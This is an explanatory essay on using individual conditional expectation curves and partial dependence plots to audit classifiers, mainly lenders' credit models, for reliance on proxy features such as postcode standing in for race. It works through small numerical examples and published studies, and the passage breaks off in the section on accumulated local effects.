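# Can individual conditional expectation curves reveal a classifier's reliance on proxy features?

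## How the curves are made and what counts as a proxy

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how a predictive model's output for a single case changes when one input changes and all the others stay fixed. People use these curves for models too complicated to read directly, and the clinical review *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) includes them among its methods for examining how a model works. An auditor might also use them to check whether a model depends on an input it should not use, or on a proxy, a seemingly harmless input that carries the same information. If the curve rises or falls as such an input changes, that looks like direct evidence that the model depends on it.

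Suppose a lender uses a classifier, a model that gives each loan applicant a probability of repaying, and has deleted race from the data but kept postcode. Of 200 applicants, half live in the north of a city and half in the south, and 80 of the southern applicants but only 20 of the northern ones belong to a minority group. Guessing group membership from postcode alone would be right for 160 of the 200. If the model lowers the predicted probability by 0.2 for a southern postcode, minority applicants lose 0.16 on average, because 80 in 100 of them live in the south, and the other applicants lose 0.04. The adjustment for postcode therefore creates an average gap of 0.12 between the groups, even though the data doesn't include race.

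Deleting the attribute is called blindness, or fairness through unawareness. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, reports that few researchers favour it, because a learning algorithm can in effect reconstruct the missing attribute from the remaining ones. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, using location as its example. Language models show the effect too. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), models set different interest rates when the prompt omitted race and the only hint was the name of the applicant's university. In *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit that used real mortgage applications, Qwen2.5-7B cited "incomplete application" as a reason for denial 78.1% of the time for Black neighbourhoods in Illinois, against 66.7% for the comparison version. For one model, the disparity extended to credit history,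 although the prompt contained no credit information.

Blindness, or withholding the protected attribute from the model, sometimes works. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) found that it did better than explicit fairness interventions on synthetic lending data. The paper gives one possible reason, which is that protected attributes may be less strongly linked to the other features there than in real data. Similarly, in the city example, the same penalty of 0.2 would have produced no gap if each half had held 50 minority applicants. Any gap that remains under blindness depends on how much the other features reveal about the protected attribute and on how the model uses those features. ICE curves help examine how the model uses them.

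### From one applicant to a curve

Write f for the fitted model, x_S for the feature under study and x_C for all the other features. The values of x_C that applicant i actually has, written x_C^(i), are that applicant's context. The ICE curve for applicant i gives the prediction at each value v of the chosen feature:

ICE_i(v) = f(v, x_C^(i))

The partial dependence (PD) plot is the average of these curves over all N applicants:

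PD(v) = (1/N) × [ICE_1(v) + ICE_2(v) + … + ICE_N(v)]

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced the PD plot, which shows an average curve, as a way to interpret any "black box" prediction method. As an additional check, he proposed computing the curve for a few contexts picked at random and comparing them with the average. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, made the individual curves the main display, with one for every data point. Some writers, including Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025) in *midr*, call a single line a ceteris paribus ("other things equal") curve and use the name ICE only for the whole collection.

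The procedure needs only the ability to run the model:

1. Choose the feature to study.
2. Choose a grid of values for it. Goldstein and colleagues take every value that occurs in the data; a shorter grid also works.
3. Copy one applicant's row once for each grid value, and write that value into the chosen column. Leave every other column alone.
4. Run the model on the copies.
5. Plot the predictions against the grid values, join the points, and mark the applicant's real value with a dot.
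6. Do the same for every other applicant.
7. At each grid value, average the predictions over all applicants. This gives the PD plot.

Computing the curves for 1,000 applicants at 20 grid values takes 20,000 predictions. Using all 1,000 observed values as the grid takes a million, so software often works with a sample. This requires neither retraining the model nor inspecting its internals.

A case small enough for pencil and paper has two features. Area is 0 for a northern postcode and 1 for a southern one, and income is in thousands. The model is

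f(area, income) = 0.2 + 0.01 × income − 0.005 × income × area

Ana lives in the north and earns 60, so her prediction is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. If we change only her postcode, to a southern one, the prediction becomes 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.5. Those two numbers are her whole ICE curve for area. The table also includes the same calculation for three more applicants.

| Applicant | Real area | Income | Prediction if north | Prediction if south | Change |
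|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | north | 60 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Ben | north | 40 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Cara | south | 40 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Dev | south | 20 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Average (PD) | | | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

Ben and Cara live in different parts of the city but have the same curve, because the curve depends only on the context, here income. An applicant's real postcode only determines where the dot sits on the curve.

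The northerners, Ana and Ben, receive an average prediction of 0.7, and the southerners, Cara and Dev, receive an average of 0.35. That is a difference of 0.35, compared with 0.2 on the PD plot. The remaining 0.15 arises because the northerners in the table earn more. Friedman preferred the PD plot to the plain group average because the group average picks up dependencies that come solely from associations between the features. Tschantz makes the same distinction in causal terms, between conditioning on a feature (looking at the people who have a given value) and intervening on it (setting the value and leaving the rest alone). Computing an ICE curve involves intervening only on the model's input, so the curve doesn't show what would happen to Ana's finances if she moved house.

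### Centred and derivative curves

Curves that start at very different heights are hard to compare by eye. The centred ICE curve removes the height by subtracting each curve's own value at a reference point v*:

centred ICE_i(v) = ICE_i(v) − ICE_i(v*)

Goldstein and colleagues found that the curves are easiest to read when v* is the lowest or highest observed value. With north as the reference, all four applicants start at 0, and at south they are at −0.3, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.1 (last column of the table). These values reflect only the effect of changing north to south, not Ana's being a better prospect than Dev to begin with.

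The derivative curve plots the slope of the ICE curve at each value of v. Area has only two values, so income makes a better example. Each extra thousand of income adds 0.01 to the prediction for a northern applicant and 0.005 for a southern one. A derivative plot for income would show two flat lines, one for Ana and Ben and a lower one for Cara and Dev. Curves from real models are rougher, so Goldstein and colleagues smooth each curve before they estimate its slope. Below the derivative curves, they plot the standard deviation of the slopes, which is higher where the slopes differ more. The textbook chapter *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* describes the derivative plot as slow to compute and "rather impractical".

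### Why additive models give parallel curves

Two features interact when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. The precise version starts from the opposite case. A feature x_S does not interact with the rest if the model splits into two parts that never mix:

f(x) = g(x_S) + h(x_C)

Take any two applicants, i and j, and subtract one ICE curve from the other at the same value v:

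ICE_i(v) − ICE_j(v) = [g(v) + h(x_C^(i))] − [g(v) + h(x_C^(j))] = h(x_C^(i)) − h(x_C^(j))

Because g(v) cancels, the distance between the curves is the same at every v, so they are parallel. Their derivative curves coincide, and so do the curves themselves once they are centred at v*, since each then equals g(v) − g(v*). If the curves are not parallel, the additive form does not hold.

The model in the table fails this test, with falls that run from 0.1 to 0.3. An additive rival is easy to write down:

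f(area, income) = 0.2 + 0.01 × income − 0.2 × area

Under the second model, Ana goes from 0.8 to 0.6, Ben and Cara from 0.6 to 0.4, and Dev from 0.4 to 0.2, so everyone loses 0.2. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.4, so the two models have identical PD plots, even though the southern postcode lowers predictions mostly for higher earners in one model and equally for everyone in the other. Goldstein and colleagues make the general point that a PD plot alone cannot show whether a model is additive.

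Lines that are not parallel may still follow a simple rule. Friedman singles out the multiplicative case, f(x) = g(x_S) × h(x_C), in which every curve is a stretched copy of the same shape. If a southern postcode halved each prediction, Ana would drop from 0.8 to 0.4 and Dev from 0.4 to 0.2, but the logarithms of their predictions would fall by the same amount. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) criticizes ICE curves for not indicating whether the underlying function is additive or multiplicative. That seems too harsh for four applicants and two features, because one can plot the curves on the original and log scales and see whether they are parallel on either, but it is fair for a plot with hundreds of crossing lines.

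*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* also cautions that curves may differ because the model has fitted noise, in which case the variation on the plot doesn't reflect real differences between patients. This matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to learn about a disease, but less to someone auditing a lender. If an overfitted model takes 0.3 off Ana's score because of her postcode, her score is still 0.3 lower even if the model learned that effect from noise.

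### Probabilities, log-odds and labels

Curves that are parallel on one scale may not be parallel on another, so readers need to know which output the vertical axis shows. Classifiers commonly offer three: a probability p between 0 and 1; the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which can take any value; and a hard label, which is the decision itself, such as "approve" whenever p is at least 0.5. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, is additive on the log-odds scale.

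Suppose a logistic regression with no interaction terms divides the odds of repayment by four for a southern postcode. For an applicant with a predicted probability of repayment of 0.8, the odds fall from 4 to 1 to even, which lowers the probability to 0.5. For an applicant at 0.2, the odds fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 16, which lowers the probability to about 0.06. On the probability scale, one curve falls by 0.3 and the other by about 0.14, and an unwary reader would mistake this difference for an interaction. On the log-odds scale, both fall by log 4 and the curves are parallel. Friedman plotted classifiers on a logarithmic scale, and Goldstein and colleagues used log-odds for their own classification example.

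Hard labels lose far more information. Suppose the lender approves any of the four applicants in the table whose probability is 0.5 or above. Ben and Cara flip from approval to refusal when the postcode changes. Ana stays approved, even though her probability drops the most, and Dev stays refused, so both have flat curves. An auditor who sees only the decisions would correctly conclude that postcode makes no difference to Ana's approval, but would miss its effect on her score. If the lender also uses the score to set interest rates, her postcode still affects what she pays.

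### Protected attributes, proxies and spurious features

A protected attribute is a characteristic that a decision should not depend on. For American lenders, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith exercise of certain consumer rights. None of these except age may be used as a variable in a credit scoring system, so lenders cannot solve the problems of a race-blind model by adding race as an input. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology lender, found that including race and gender as inputs brought a model's risk estimates into line with actual defaults for every group, but noted that using such a model to underwrite loans would be illegal.

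A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about a protected attribute or about some other signal the model should not use. Tschantz distinguishes two senses of the word. The sentence "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" is about the data and would hold even if no model existed. It concerns what Tschantz calls capacity, which is how accurately the feature can recreate the attribute. The sentence "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" is about what a particular model does. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) builds on the same distinction, and its example of capacity is postal code in a city whose neighbourhoods divide along ethnic lines.

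Many features have some capacity to act as a proxy, though the degree varies. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, mentions that length of credit history can stand in for age, and that lenders regard credit scores as acceptable even though the scores clearly differ between demographic groups. A feature can also be a strong proxy at only some of its values. Sharma imagines a yes-or-no feature that is 0 for everyone outside a group and 1 for some of its members. If only five of 100 members have the value 1, the overall correlation with membership is weak, but a 1 identifies a member with certainty. Sharma also distinguishes simple proxies from complex ones, in which several features reveal the attribute together, and Tschantz notes that each of these features may seem harmless on its own. Complex proxies are therefore a problem for a method that changes one feature at a time.

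A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data, but for a reason that doesn't hold when the classifier is used. Suppose one of the lender's branches happened to open next to a large employer, and its customers repaid well until the employer left. The branch code will predict repayment in the old records but not for new applicants. A spurious feature doesn't have to involve a protected group. The branch code stands in for steady employment, much as postcode may stand in for race, and an ICE curve is made the same way for either.

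### Two questions about one curve

The table shows that the model relies on postcode for the four applicants, since their predictions fall when the postcode changes. It doesn't show whether the model does so because postcode stands in for something else. The south of the city may be where the minority lives, and the model may have learned to penalize southern postcodes from decades of unequal lending. Or the south may flood every spring, and flooded households may miss payments. Either history could produce the same formula, and the curves would then be identical.

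Goldstein and colleagues fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to data on 332 Pima Indians, 109 of whom had diabetes. Predicted diabetes risk rose on average with the thickness of the skin over the triceps, which they found unsurprising because skin thickness "is a proxy for obesity". The plot shows the rise, but they relied on medical knowledge to call skin thickness a proxy.

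The difference can decide a legal case. Under the CFPB's 2026 rule, the federal credit law covers neutral criteria only where they work as proxies for protected characteristics and someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disfavour people on that basis. A falling curve for postcode would not come close to proving that. The law is unsettled. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a National Consumer Law Center guide for consumer attorneys, gives the rule's effective date as July 21, 2026, and notes a pending suit in the District of Columbia. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced on October 29 another suit, in Massachusetts, over changes that include ending liability for neutral practices with discriminatory effects.

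How much an auditor can infer from the curves is disputed. The argument for them, based on the work of Goldstein and colleagues, is that they keep each applicant's context separate and so reveal reliance that an average hides. One objection, which appears in the textbook chapter *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)*, is that when features are correlated, some points on a curve represent combinations that rarely occur, so the model's output there may be a poor guide to how it treats real people. The other objection is that although the curve accurately records the model's response, that response alone is not proxy use. Under the definition by Datta and colleagues that Tschantz reports, proxy use also requires an association between the feature and the protected attribute.

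## The case that individual curves reveal reliance that averages hide

An average curve can be flat because the model ignores a feature, or because the feature raises some predictions and lowers others by the same amount. Suppose that in the lender's model, a southern postcode lowers a renter's predicted probability by 0.2 and raises a homeowner's by 0.2. If half of the 200 applicants rent, the PD plot for postcode is flat, even though the model relies on postcode for every applicant. Postcode can still put one group at a disadvantage. If 60 of the 80 minority applicants in the south rent and 20 own, the southern postcode lowers their predicted probabilities by 0.1 on average. An auditor who saw only the PD plot would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't rely on postcode.

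Goldstein and colleagues designed ICE plots largely to deal with this cancellation, which *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) calls aggregation bias. Cancellation is still easy to mistake for the absence of an effect. *On the global feature importance for interpretable and trustworthy heat demand forecasting* (2026) states that a flat PD plot "implies little or no effect" and measures a feature's importance by how much its PD values vary. It also recommends ICE plots, however, for effects that averaging might conceal.

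### A flat average made of steep lines

To show how badly an average can mislead, Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations from a known formula:

Y = 0.2·X1 − 5·X2 + 10·X2·1(X3 ≥ 0) + noise

The three features are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The term 1(X3 ≥ 0) equals 1 when X3 is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. They then fitted a boosted tree model, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting earlier trees' errors.

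Leave out the noise, which no model can predict, and the formula splits into two cases:

- if X3 < 0, the prediction is 0.2·X1 − 5·X2
- if X3 ≥ 0, the prediction is 0.2·X1 + 5·X2

The ICE curve for X2 is therefore a straight line with a slope of −5 or +5, depending on X3. As X2 goes from −1 to 1, the prediction falls by 10 in some contexts and rises by 10 in the others, while X1 affects only the height of the line. For the PD plot, let p be the share of observations with X3 ≥ 0 and m the mean of X1:

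PD(v) = 0.2·m + (1 − p)·(−5v) + p·(5v) = 0.2·m + (10p − 5)·v

When p is one half, the slope is zero and v drops out. The boosted model only approximates the formula, but its plots looked much the same. The individual curves rose or fell in nearly straight lines, and the average was nearly flat. Goldstein and colleagues call the conclusion that X2 doesn't matter "plainly wrong", because a scatterplot of X2 against Y shows the relationship.

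In a real sample, p is rarely exactly one half. If 520 of the 1,000 observations have X3 ≥ 0, the PD slope for X2 is 0.2, the same as the slope for X1. Someone who ranked features by the steepness of their PD plots would rank the two equally, although X2's effect is 25 times as large as X1's in every context.

Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, measured feature importance in the same example. They drew 10,000 ICE curves directly from the formula, without fitting a model. They defined importance as the standard deviation of the prediction along a curve. They calculated this for the PD plot, then calculated it for each ICE curve and averaged the results.

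| Feature | Importance from the PD plot | Average importance from the ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| X2 | 0.003 | 2.908 |
| X3 | 0.010 | 2.505 |

The weakest feature ranks first by the PD plot and last by the ICE curves. As a rough check, values spread evenly from −1 to 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.58, so a line with a slope of 0.2 gives about 0.12 and a line with a slope of 5 or −5 gives about 2.9. Palar and colleagues prove for certain classes of function that the ICE figure is never smaller than the PD figure, but this holds for any model, because the standard deviation of an average of curves cannot exceed the average of their standard deviations. A large gap between the two figures is therefore a quick warning that effects are cancelling.

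X3 also has a flat average, but for a different reason. Its ICE curve is a step at zero whose height is 10 times the applicant's value of X2. The prediction rises by 5 when X2 is 0.5, falls by 5 when X2 is −0.5, and doesn't change when X2 is zero. Goldstein and colleagues used derivative curves to locate the fitted model's step between −0.025 and 0.025, so an auditor can see where the model switches from one treatment of X2 to the other.

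Curved effects can also cancel out in the average. In a synthetic test in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, the ICE curves for one feature are parabolas, some opening upwards and some downwards, and their average is close to zero. The same pattern appears in three kinds of model.

These examples were built so that opposing effects cancel, and Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are stylized. Real data usually show a milder effect. When Goldstein and colleagues fitted a random forest to house prices in Boston census tracts and varied the average age of the homes, the PD plot was largely flat, with perhaps a slight decline. But the predicted price rose with age for some tracts and fell for others, with cumulative differences of up to about 14% of the range of prices. When they coloured the curves by number of rooms, tracts with larger homes mostly went up and tracts with smaller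 homes mostly went down. In a neural network trained on white wines, the average predicted quality rose with pH, but for many low-alcohol wines it fell over the lower part of the pH range. By contrast, the textbook chapter *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* plots a model of bicycle rentals whose curves all follow the same course, so the PD plot is already a good summary.

### Two treatments for depression

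The clearest real example in Goldstein and colleagues comes from a clinical trial. They used data from 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy (a form of one-to-one counselling) or the antidepressant paroxetine. Their model was BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), which adds up many small trees. It used the treatment and 37 patient characteristics to predict each patient's score after 15 weeks on the Hamilton scale, where a lower score means less depression.

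The PD plot for treatment was flat. The ICE curves crossed, and after centring they ended anywhere from 3 points below to 3 points above where they started. So the model predicted a score 3 points better on paroxetine for some patients and 3 points better on cognitive therapy for others. Marital status accounted for part of this difference. The model generally predicted better scores on cognitive therapy for married patients and on paroxetine for unmarried ones. Goldstein and colleagues also ran a visual test for additivity, which supported the interaction.

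*The Personalized Advantage Index* (DeRubeis, Cohen and colleagues, 2014) reports that the trial assigned treatments at random. A patient who received therapy could just as easily have received the drug, so both ends of these curves describe something that could easily have happened. This makes the example unusually favourable to ICE curves. Nobody assigns postcodes at random, and changing one on a loan application may produce an applicant unlike any in the data.

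There is also some evidence that the split is not specific to one algorithm. DeRubeis and colleagues used ordinary regression on 154 patients from the trial and likewise found that being married or living with a partner favoured cognitive therapy. They predicted each patient's score under both treatments from a model fitted without that patient. For 92 patients, the two predictions differed by at least 3 points, the usual threshold for clinical significance. Among these 92, patients randomly assigned to the treatment predicted to be better for them finished 3.58 points lower, on average, than those assigned to the other one. Across all 154 patients, the difference was 1.78 points and not statistically significant.

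This is encouraging but not independent confirmation, because it comes from the same trial and the researchers had picked their predictors using the same patients. BART's fit is also hard to judge, because it explained about 40% of the variation in its training data, which is weak evidence of how well it predicts for new patients. A doctor choosing a treatment should worry about both problems, but they matter much less to an auditor. Even if the patients' real responses are different, the model's prediction for some of them changes by 3 points with the treatment, and the PD plot does not show this.

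### Skin thickness and diabetes

The diabetes classifier from Goldstein and colleagues, in which skin thickness stands in for obesity, is closer to the problem of proxies. The random forest misclassified 22% of the 332 people when the researchers classified each person using only trees that had not trained on that person's data. Always predicting "no diabetes" would have been wrong for 33%, so the model had learned something useful.

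Here the average curve rises, but few individual curves follow it closely. For many people with thick skin folds, predicted risk stays flat, while for others with similar measurements it climbs far more than the average. The curves diverge most where thickness is slightly above 30 millimetres. The plot uses log-odds, so the probability scale doesn't explain the differences. An auditor who read only the PD plot would rightly conclude that the model relies on skin thickness, but would think the effect was moderate for everyone, when it is large for some people and absent for others.

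The curves give less clear evidence about obesity. R Documentation's *Diabetes in Pima Indian Women* lists body mass index, a more direct measure of obesity, as another column in the same data, so each curve for skin thickness holds body mass index fixed. A flat curve means that skin thickness makes no difference to that woman's prediction given her body mass index, but her obesity may still affect the prediction through the other column. Similarly, an applicant's postcode curve in a lender's model could be flat while the model gets the same information from the average house price in the neighbourhood.

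In a footnote, Goldstein and colleagues concede that the highest curves belong mainly to younger people, for whom the effect of thick skin folds is an extrapolation. The most dramatic curves therefore partly show the forest's predictions for combinations that were rare or absent in its training data. They knew about this risk and included a simulation with an empty quadrant to illustrate it. The finding that the forest responds to skin thickness stands, because the forest does make those predictions. But the footnote weakens any claim about how much skin thickness changes the predictions that young patients actually receive.

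### What moving and flat curves guarantee

Suppose applicant i's curve has different heights at two values, a and b:

f(a, x_C^(i)) ≠ f(b, x_C^(i))

Any two points on an individual conditional expectation curve come from inputs that are identical except for one feature, so that feature must account for any difference in the model's output. If a curve is not flat, the model relies on that feature when the other features have those values. This holds regardless of the type of model, the accuracy of its predictions or the correlations in the data, as long as the model always gives the same output for the same input. Anyone who can run the model can repeat the comparison.

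If every curve is flat, this shows only that changing that feature alone does not change the model's output at any tested value in any tested context. A grid of 20, 40 and 60 for income would miss a penalty that applies only between 45 and 55. A sample with no applicants under 21 would miss a postcode penalty that applies only to them. The model may still respond when the feature changes together with another one.

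The average of flat lines is flat, so if a PD plot isn't flat, at least one of the ICE curves it averages isn't flat either. ICE curves therefore detect every case of reliance that a PD plot detects on the same applicants and grid. They also detect cases that the PD plot misses, such as reliance on X2 in the simulation.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) presents a method for auditing hiring software that has the same one-sided guarantee. The method replaces a candidate's protected attributes and listed proxies with the values of the advantaged group, then scores the candidate again. It flags a decision only if the outcome changes, so every flag comes with a concrete example. But it isn't guaranteed to find every problem, because it can miss proxies that aren't on the list. Unlike an ICE curve, the method changes several features at once and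 checks whether the decision changes, not just the score.

Neither guarantee for ICE curves concerns the size of an effect. A classifier relies on postcode in the strict sense even if changing the postcode shifts a predicted probability by only 0.0001, and curves from a flexible model may vary slightly almost everywhere. An auditor therefore has to decide how large a movement matters, preferably before looking at the plot.

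The curves also don't add up to the prediction, which helps to explain why they did little better than PD plots in part of a test by Britton (2019). In *VINE*, Britton tried to rebuild a model's predictions by reading each feature's contribution off a plot and adding the contributions together. A case's own ICE curves did scarcely better than the PD plots on two of three datasets, but far better on the third, which measured diabetes severity. Britton suspects that extrapolation caused the weak results.

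Double counting could produce the same result. Under the simulation formula without the small X1 term, the prediction is 2.5 when X2 is 0.5 and X3 is above zero. Measured from the middle of each curve, the ICE curves for X2 and X3 each contribute 2.5, for a total of 5, while the two PD plots contribute 0. Both totals are off by 2.5, even though the ICE curves show the model's reliance on X2 and X3 and the PD plots don't. Curves that detect reliance well can therefore still score poorly on Britton's test.

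### What an auditor needs to draw the curves

Outside auditors often cannot see a model's code or training data, but they can still compute ICE curves if they can get its predictions. They also need realistic cases to feed in, because these supply the contexts in which the feature is varied.

ICE curves are computed from the model that the lender is actually using. Deleting postcode and retraining produces a different model, which may rely more on house prices or some other substitute, so its behaviour is poor evidence about the original.

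Individual curves usually take no more computation than a PD plot, as Palar and colleagues point out. For some tree-based models, however, the Python library scikit-learn defaults to a faster method that computes only the average, according to its guide *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*. An analyst who wants the individual curves has to request them and accept the slower calculation. The original R software is also still in use. Goldstein, Kapelner and Bleich (2026) released version 1.2 of *Individual Conditional Expectation Plot Toolbox* in January.

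Perhaps the greatest practical advantage of individual curves is that each one belongs to a real case. If Ana's score falls by 0.3 when only her postcode changes, the auditor can open her file, see what else is in it and ask the lender to justify the difference. Barach argues that this detail matters because candidates contest their own rejections and reviewers reconsider particular cases, and a group average helps with neither. In Barach's evaluation, reviewing the top-ranked 5% of decisions found 55% of the candidates whom the proxies had harmed, against 6% when reviewers went by group membership. "Harmed" there means that the decision changed under the method's own substitution, so the figures measure how well the method directs a reviewer's time, not whether it correctly identifies discrimination.

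With thousands of cases, it is easy to lose track of individuals. Britton notes that the lines overlap and hide interesting ones, and that in practice people read an ICE plot as a general picture of the model. The usual remedy in *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* is to make the lines transparent or draw only a sample. But if postcode affects 10 applicants in 1,000, a random sample of 50 lines will include none of them about 60% of the time. It is safer for an auditor to calculate every curve, rank the applicants by the difference between their curve's highest and lowest points, and start with the largest differences.

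## The case that the curves question the model where it has no data

Ranking applicants by how far their curves move can mislead, because the largest movements may come from combinations of values that no real applicant has. Ana, who lives in the north and earns 60, lost more than anyone else when her postcode changed, but her loss depends on how the model scores southern high earners, and the table contains none. Ben's loss of 0.2 has better support, because changing his postcode produces an applicant just like Cara, who lives in the south and also earns 40.

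Proxies make this problem hard to avoid. One feature can stand in for another only if the two vary together, so changing one while holding the other fixed tends to produce an unlikely combination. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Permutation importance measures the importance of pregnancy by shuffling that column among all the rows and seeing how much the model's errors grow. In the shuffled data, men are as likely as women to be pregnant. Hooker and Mentch argue that PD plots and ICE curves share this flaw, because all three methods rely on extrapolation to combinations of values with little or no training data nearby.

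### A test with a known answer

Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a formula, so that they could compare each method's results with the truth:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

Every feature is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The features are independent, except that in one version x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9. For each version, the researchers drew 2,000 observations and fitted a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression. They repeated this 50 times and averaged the results.

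When all ten features were independent, permutation importance ranked them in order of their coefficients for all three models. At a correlation of 0.9, the order stayed correct for the linear regression. For the forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same coefficient as x1 and x2, and often above x9, which has a larger one. In a variant of the experiment, larger samples eliminated the distortion from weak correlation but only reduced the distortion from strong correlation.

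The ICE curves were also distorted, most visibly for the neural networks. Hooker and Mentch started each curve from a typical point, with x1 equal to x2, and then varied x1. At a correlation of 0.9, the neural networks' curves were far from the true straight line, even though each plotted curve was an average over 50 fitted models. In a simpler test with two correlated features, where only x1 affected the outcome, the curves were reasonably accurate near the data but could be far from the truth elsewhere. The forests also gave x2 too much influence.

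For a linear model, the curves are right whatever the correlation. If b_j is the model's coefficient for feature j, then

ICE_i(v) = C_i + b_j × v

where C_i adds up the terms for case i's other features. The slope is b_j everywhere, with or without data nearby. Hooker and Mentch conclude that misleading results require both correlated features and a flexible model. This is less reassuring than it sounds. A linear model extrapolates just as far as a neural network, and in this test its extrapolations are correct because the true formula is also a straight line.

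### Why a forest responds to an irrelevant feature

A decision tree divides the training cases into boxes, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome in the leaf where a new case falls. Each leaf must contain some training cases, so a leaf that covers an empty region must also extend into a region with data. When x1 and x2 have a strong positive correlation, there are no cases with a high x1 and a low x2. The leaf covering that region contains cases where both values are low in some trees, and cases where both are high in others. The forest averages these trees, so its prediction there depends partly on x2, even if only x1 affects the outcome.

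Suppose a lender has four past borrowers, who earn 20, 40, 60 and 80 thousand. Average house prices in their neighbourhoods are 100, 200, 300 and 400 thousand, in the same order. Their chances of repaying are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and depend only on income. A forest of two trees might look like this:

- Tree A splits on income at 50 and predicts 0.3 below and 0.7 above.
- Tree B splits on house price at 250 and predicts 0.3 below and 0.7 above.

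Both trees make the same predictions for all four borrowers, so they fit the data equally well. But if we lower only the house price for the borrower who earns 80, from 400 to 100, tree A still predicts 0.7 while tree B predicts 0.3, and the forest's prediction falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The ICE curve therefore shows an effect of house price, although house prices have no effect on repayment.

Hooker and Mentch add that correlated features can gain importance together. In the ten-feature test, x1 and x2 jointly carried a stronger signal than any other single feature with the same coefficient, so the trees split on one or the other more often.

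### Whether the response still counts

One reply is that the forest does use house price, and a curve that changes with price proves this reliance regardless of where the data lie. Hooker and Mentch compare the curves with the formula that generated the data, but an auditor wants to know about the fitted model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) draws a similar distinction for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features, and describes settings that favour explaining the model and others that favour explaining the data.

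*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that looking only at the model ignores the setting where people use it. In a loan example from that debate, an applicant lowers the risk of default by changing one feature, but people often cannot change one feature at a time. The objection is strong if the curves are meant as advice to applicants, but weaker for an audit, which compares how the model treats two people and doesn't require either of them to change a feature.

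Goldstein and colleagues argue that ICE plots help people notice extrapolation. They simulated 1,000 observations from

Y = 10·X1² + 1(X2 ≥ 0) + noise

with both features between −1 and 1 but no cases in which both were positive. They fitted a random forest, drew ICE curves for X1 and marked each case's real value with a dot. On the curves for cases with positive X2, there were no dots where X1 was positive, yet the curves still rose roughly in line with X1². The forest had carried over the pattern from cases with negative X2. The researchers point out that another algorithm would probably extrapolate differently, and that whether the result is acceptable depends on the application.

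They used the dots the same way in their wine example. For many wines low in alcohol, predicted quality began to rise again at higher pH, but that region had no data points. They attributed the rise to the trend among wines high in alcohol.

The dots work well in the simulation because there are only two features and the researchers coloured the curves by X2. With 40 features, a dot shows one applicant's actual value, but not whether any otherwise similar applicants have the remaining values along the curve. Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing a solid line only over values that are plausible given the other features. They could calculate that range because they had generated the data. An auditor would have to estimate it, which becomes harder as the number of features grows.

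Even with a good estimate, it would be a mistake to discard every response outside the range. Some combinations can never occur. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. It doesn't matter how a lender's model would score them. But someone who earns 80 in a neighbourhood with house prices of 100 is merely unusual. The small forest gives this applicant 0.5, while a model that used income alone would give 0.7. If the lender approves applicants at 0.6 or above, this person is refused the loan because the model uses house price.

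People who break the usual pattern are also the ones a proxy misjudges. If housing discrimination has kept well-paid minority families in cheap neighbourhoods, those families will be overrepresented among high earners in areas with low house prices. An auditor who kept only the responses near the bulk of the data would miss the harm to these families. A response can also become relevant later, for example if the lender expands to a city where income and house prices are less closely linked.

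The auditor therefore needs to check whether any real applicants resemble the altered one. For Ana, these would be southerners who earn about 60 and are otherwise similar to her, preferably found in recent applications as well as the training data. If there are some, her loss of 0.3 describes a difference in treatment between real people. If there are none, someone who knows the city can judge whether such applicants are impossible or only rare. It makes sense to rank the curves first by how much they move over values with real counterparts, then examine the other large movements separately. All this assumes that the model was built in good faith, because curves drawn where there is no data can't rule out that a builder has hidden the model's reliance on a proxy.

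### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots avoid most extrapolation by making only short moves. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed them as a replacement for PD plots. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals with about the same number of cases in each.
2. For each case, set the feature to the upper and then the lower edge of the case's own interval, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
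3. Average these differences within each interval.
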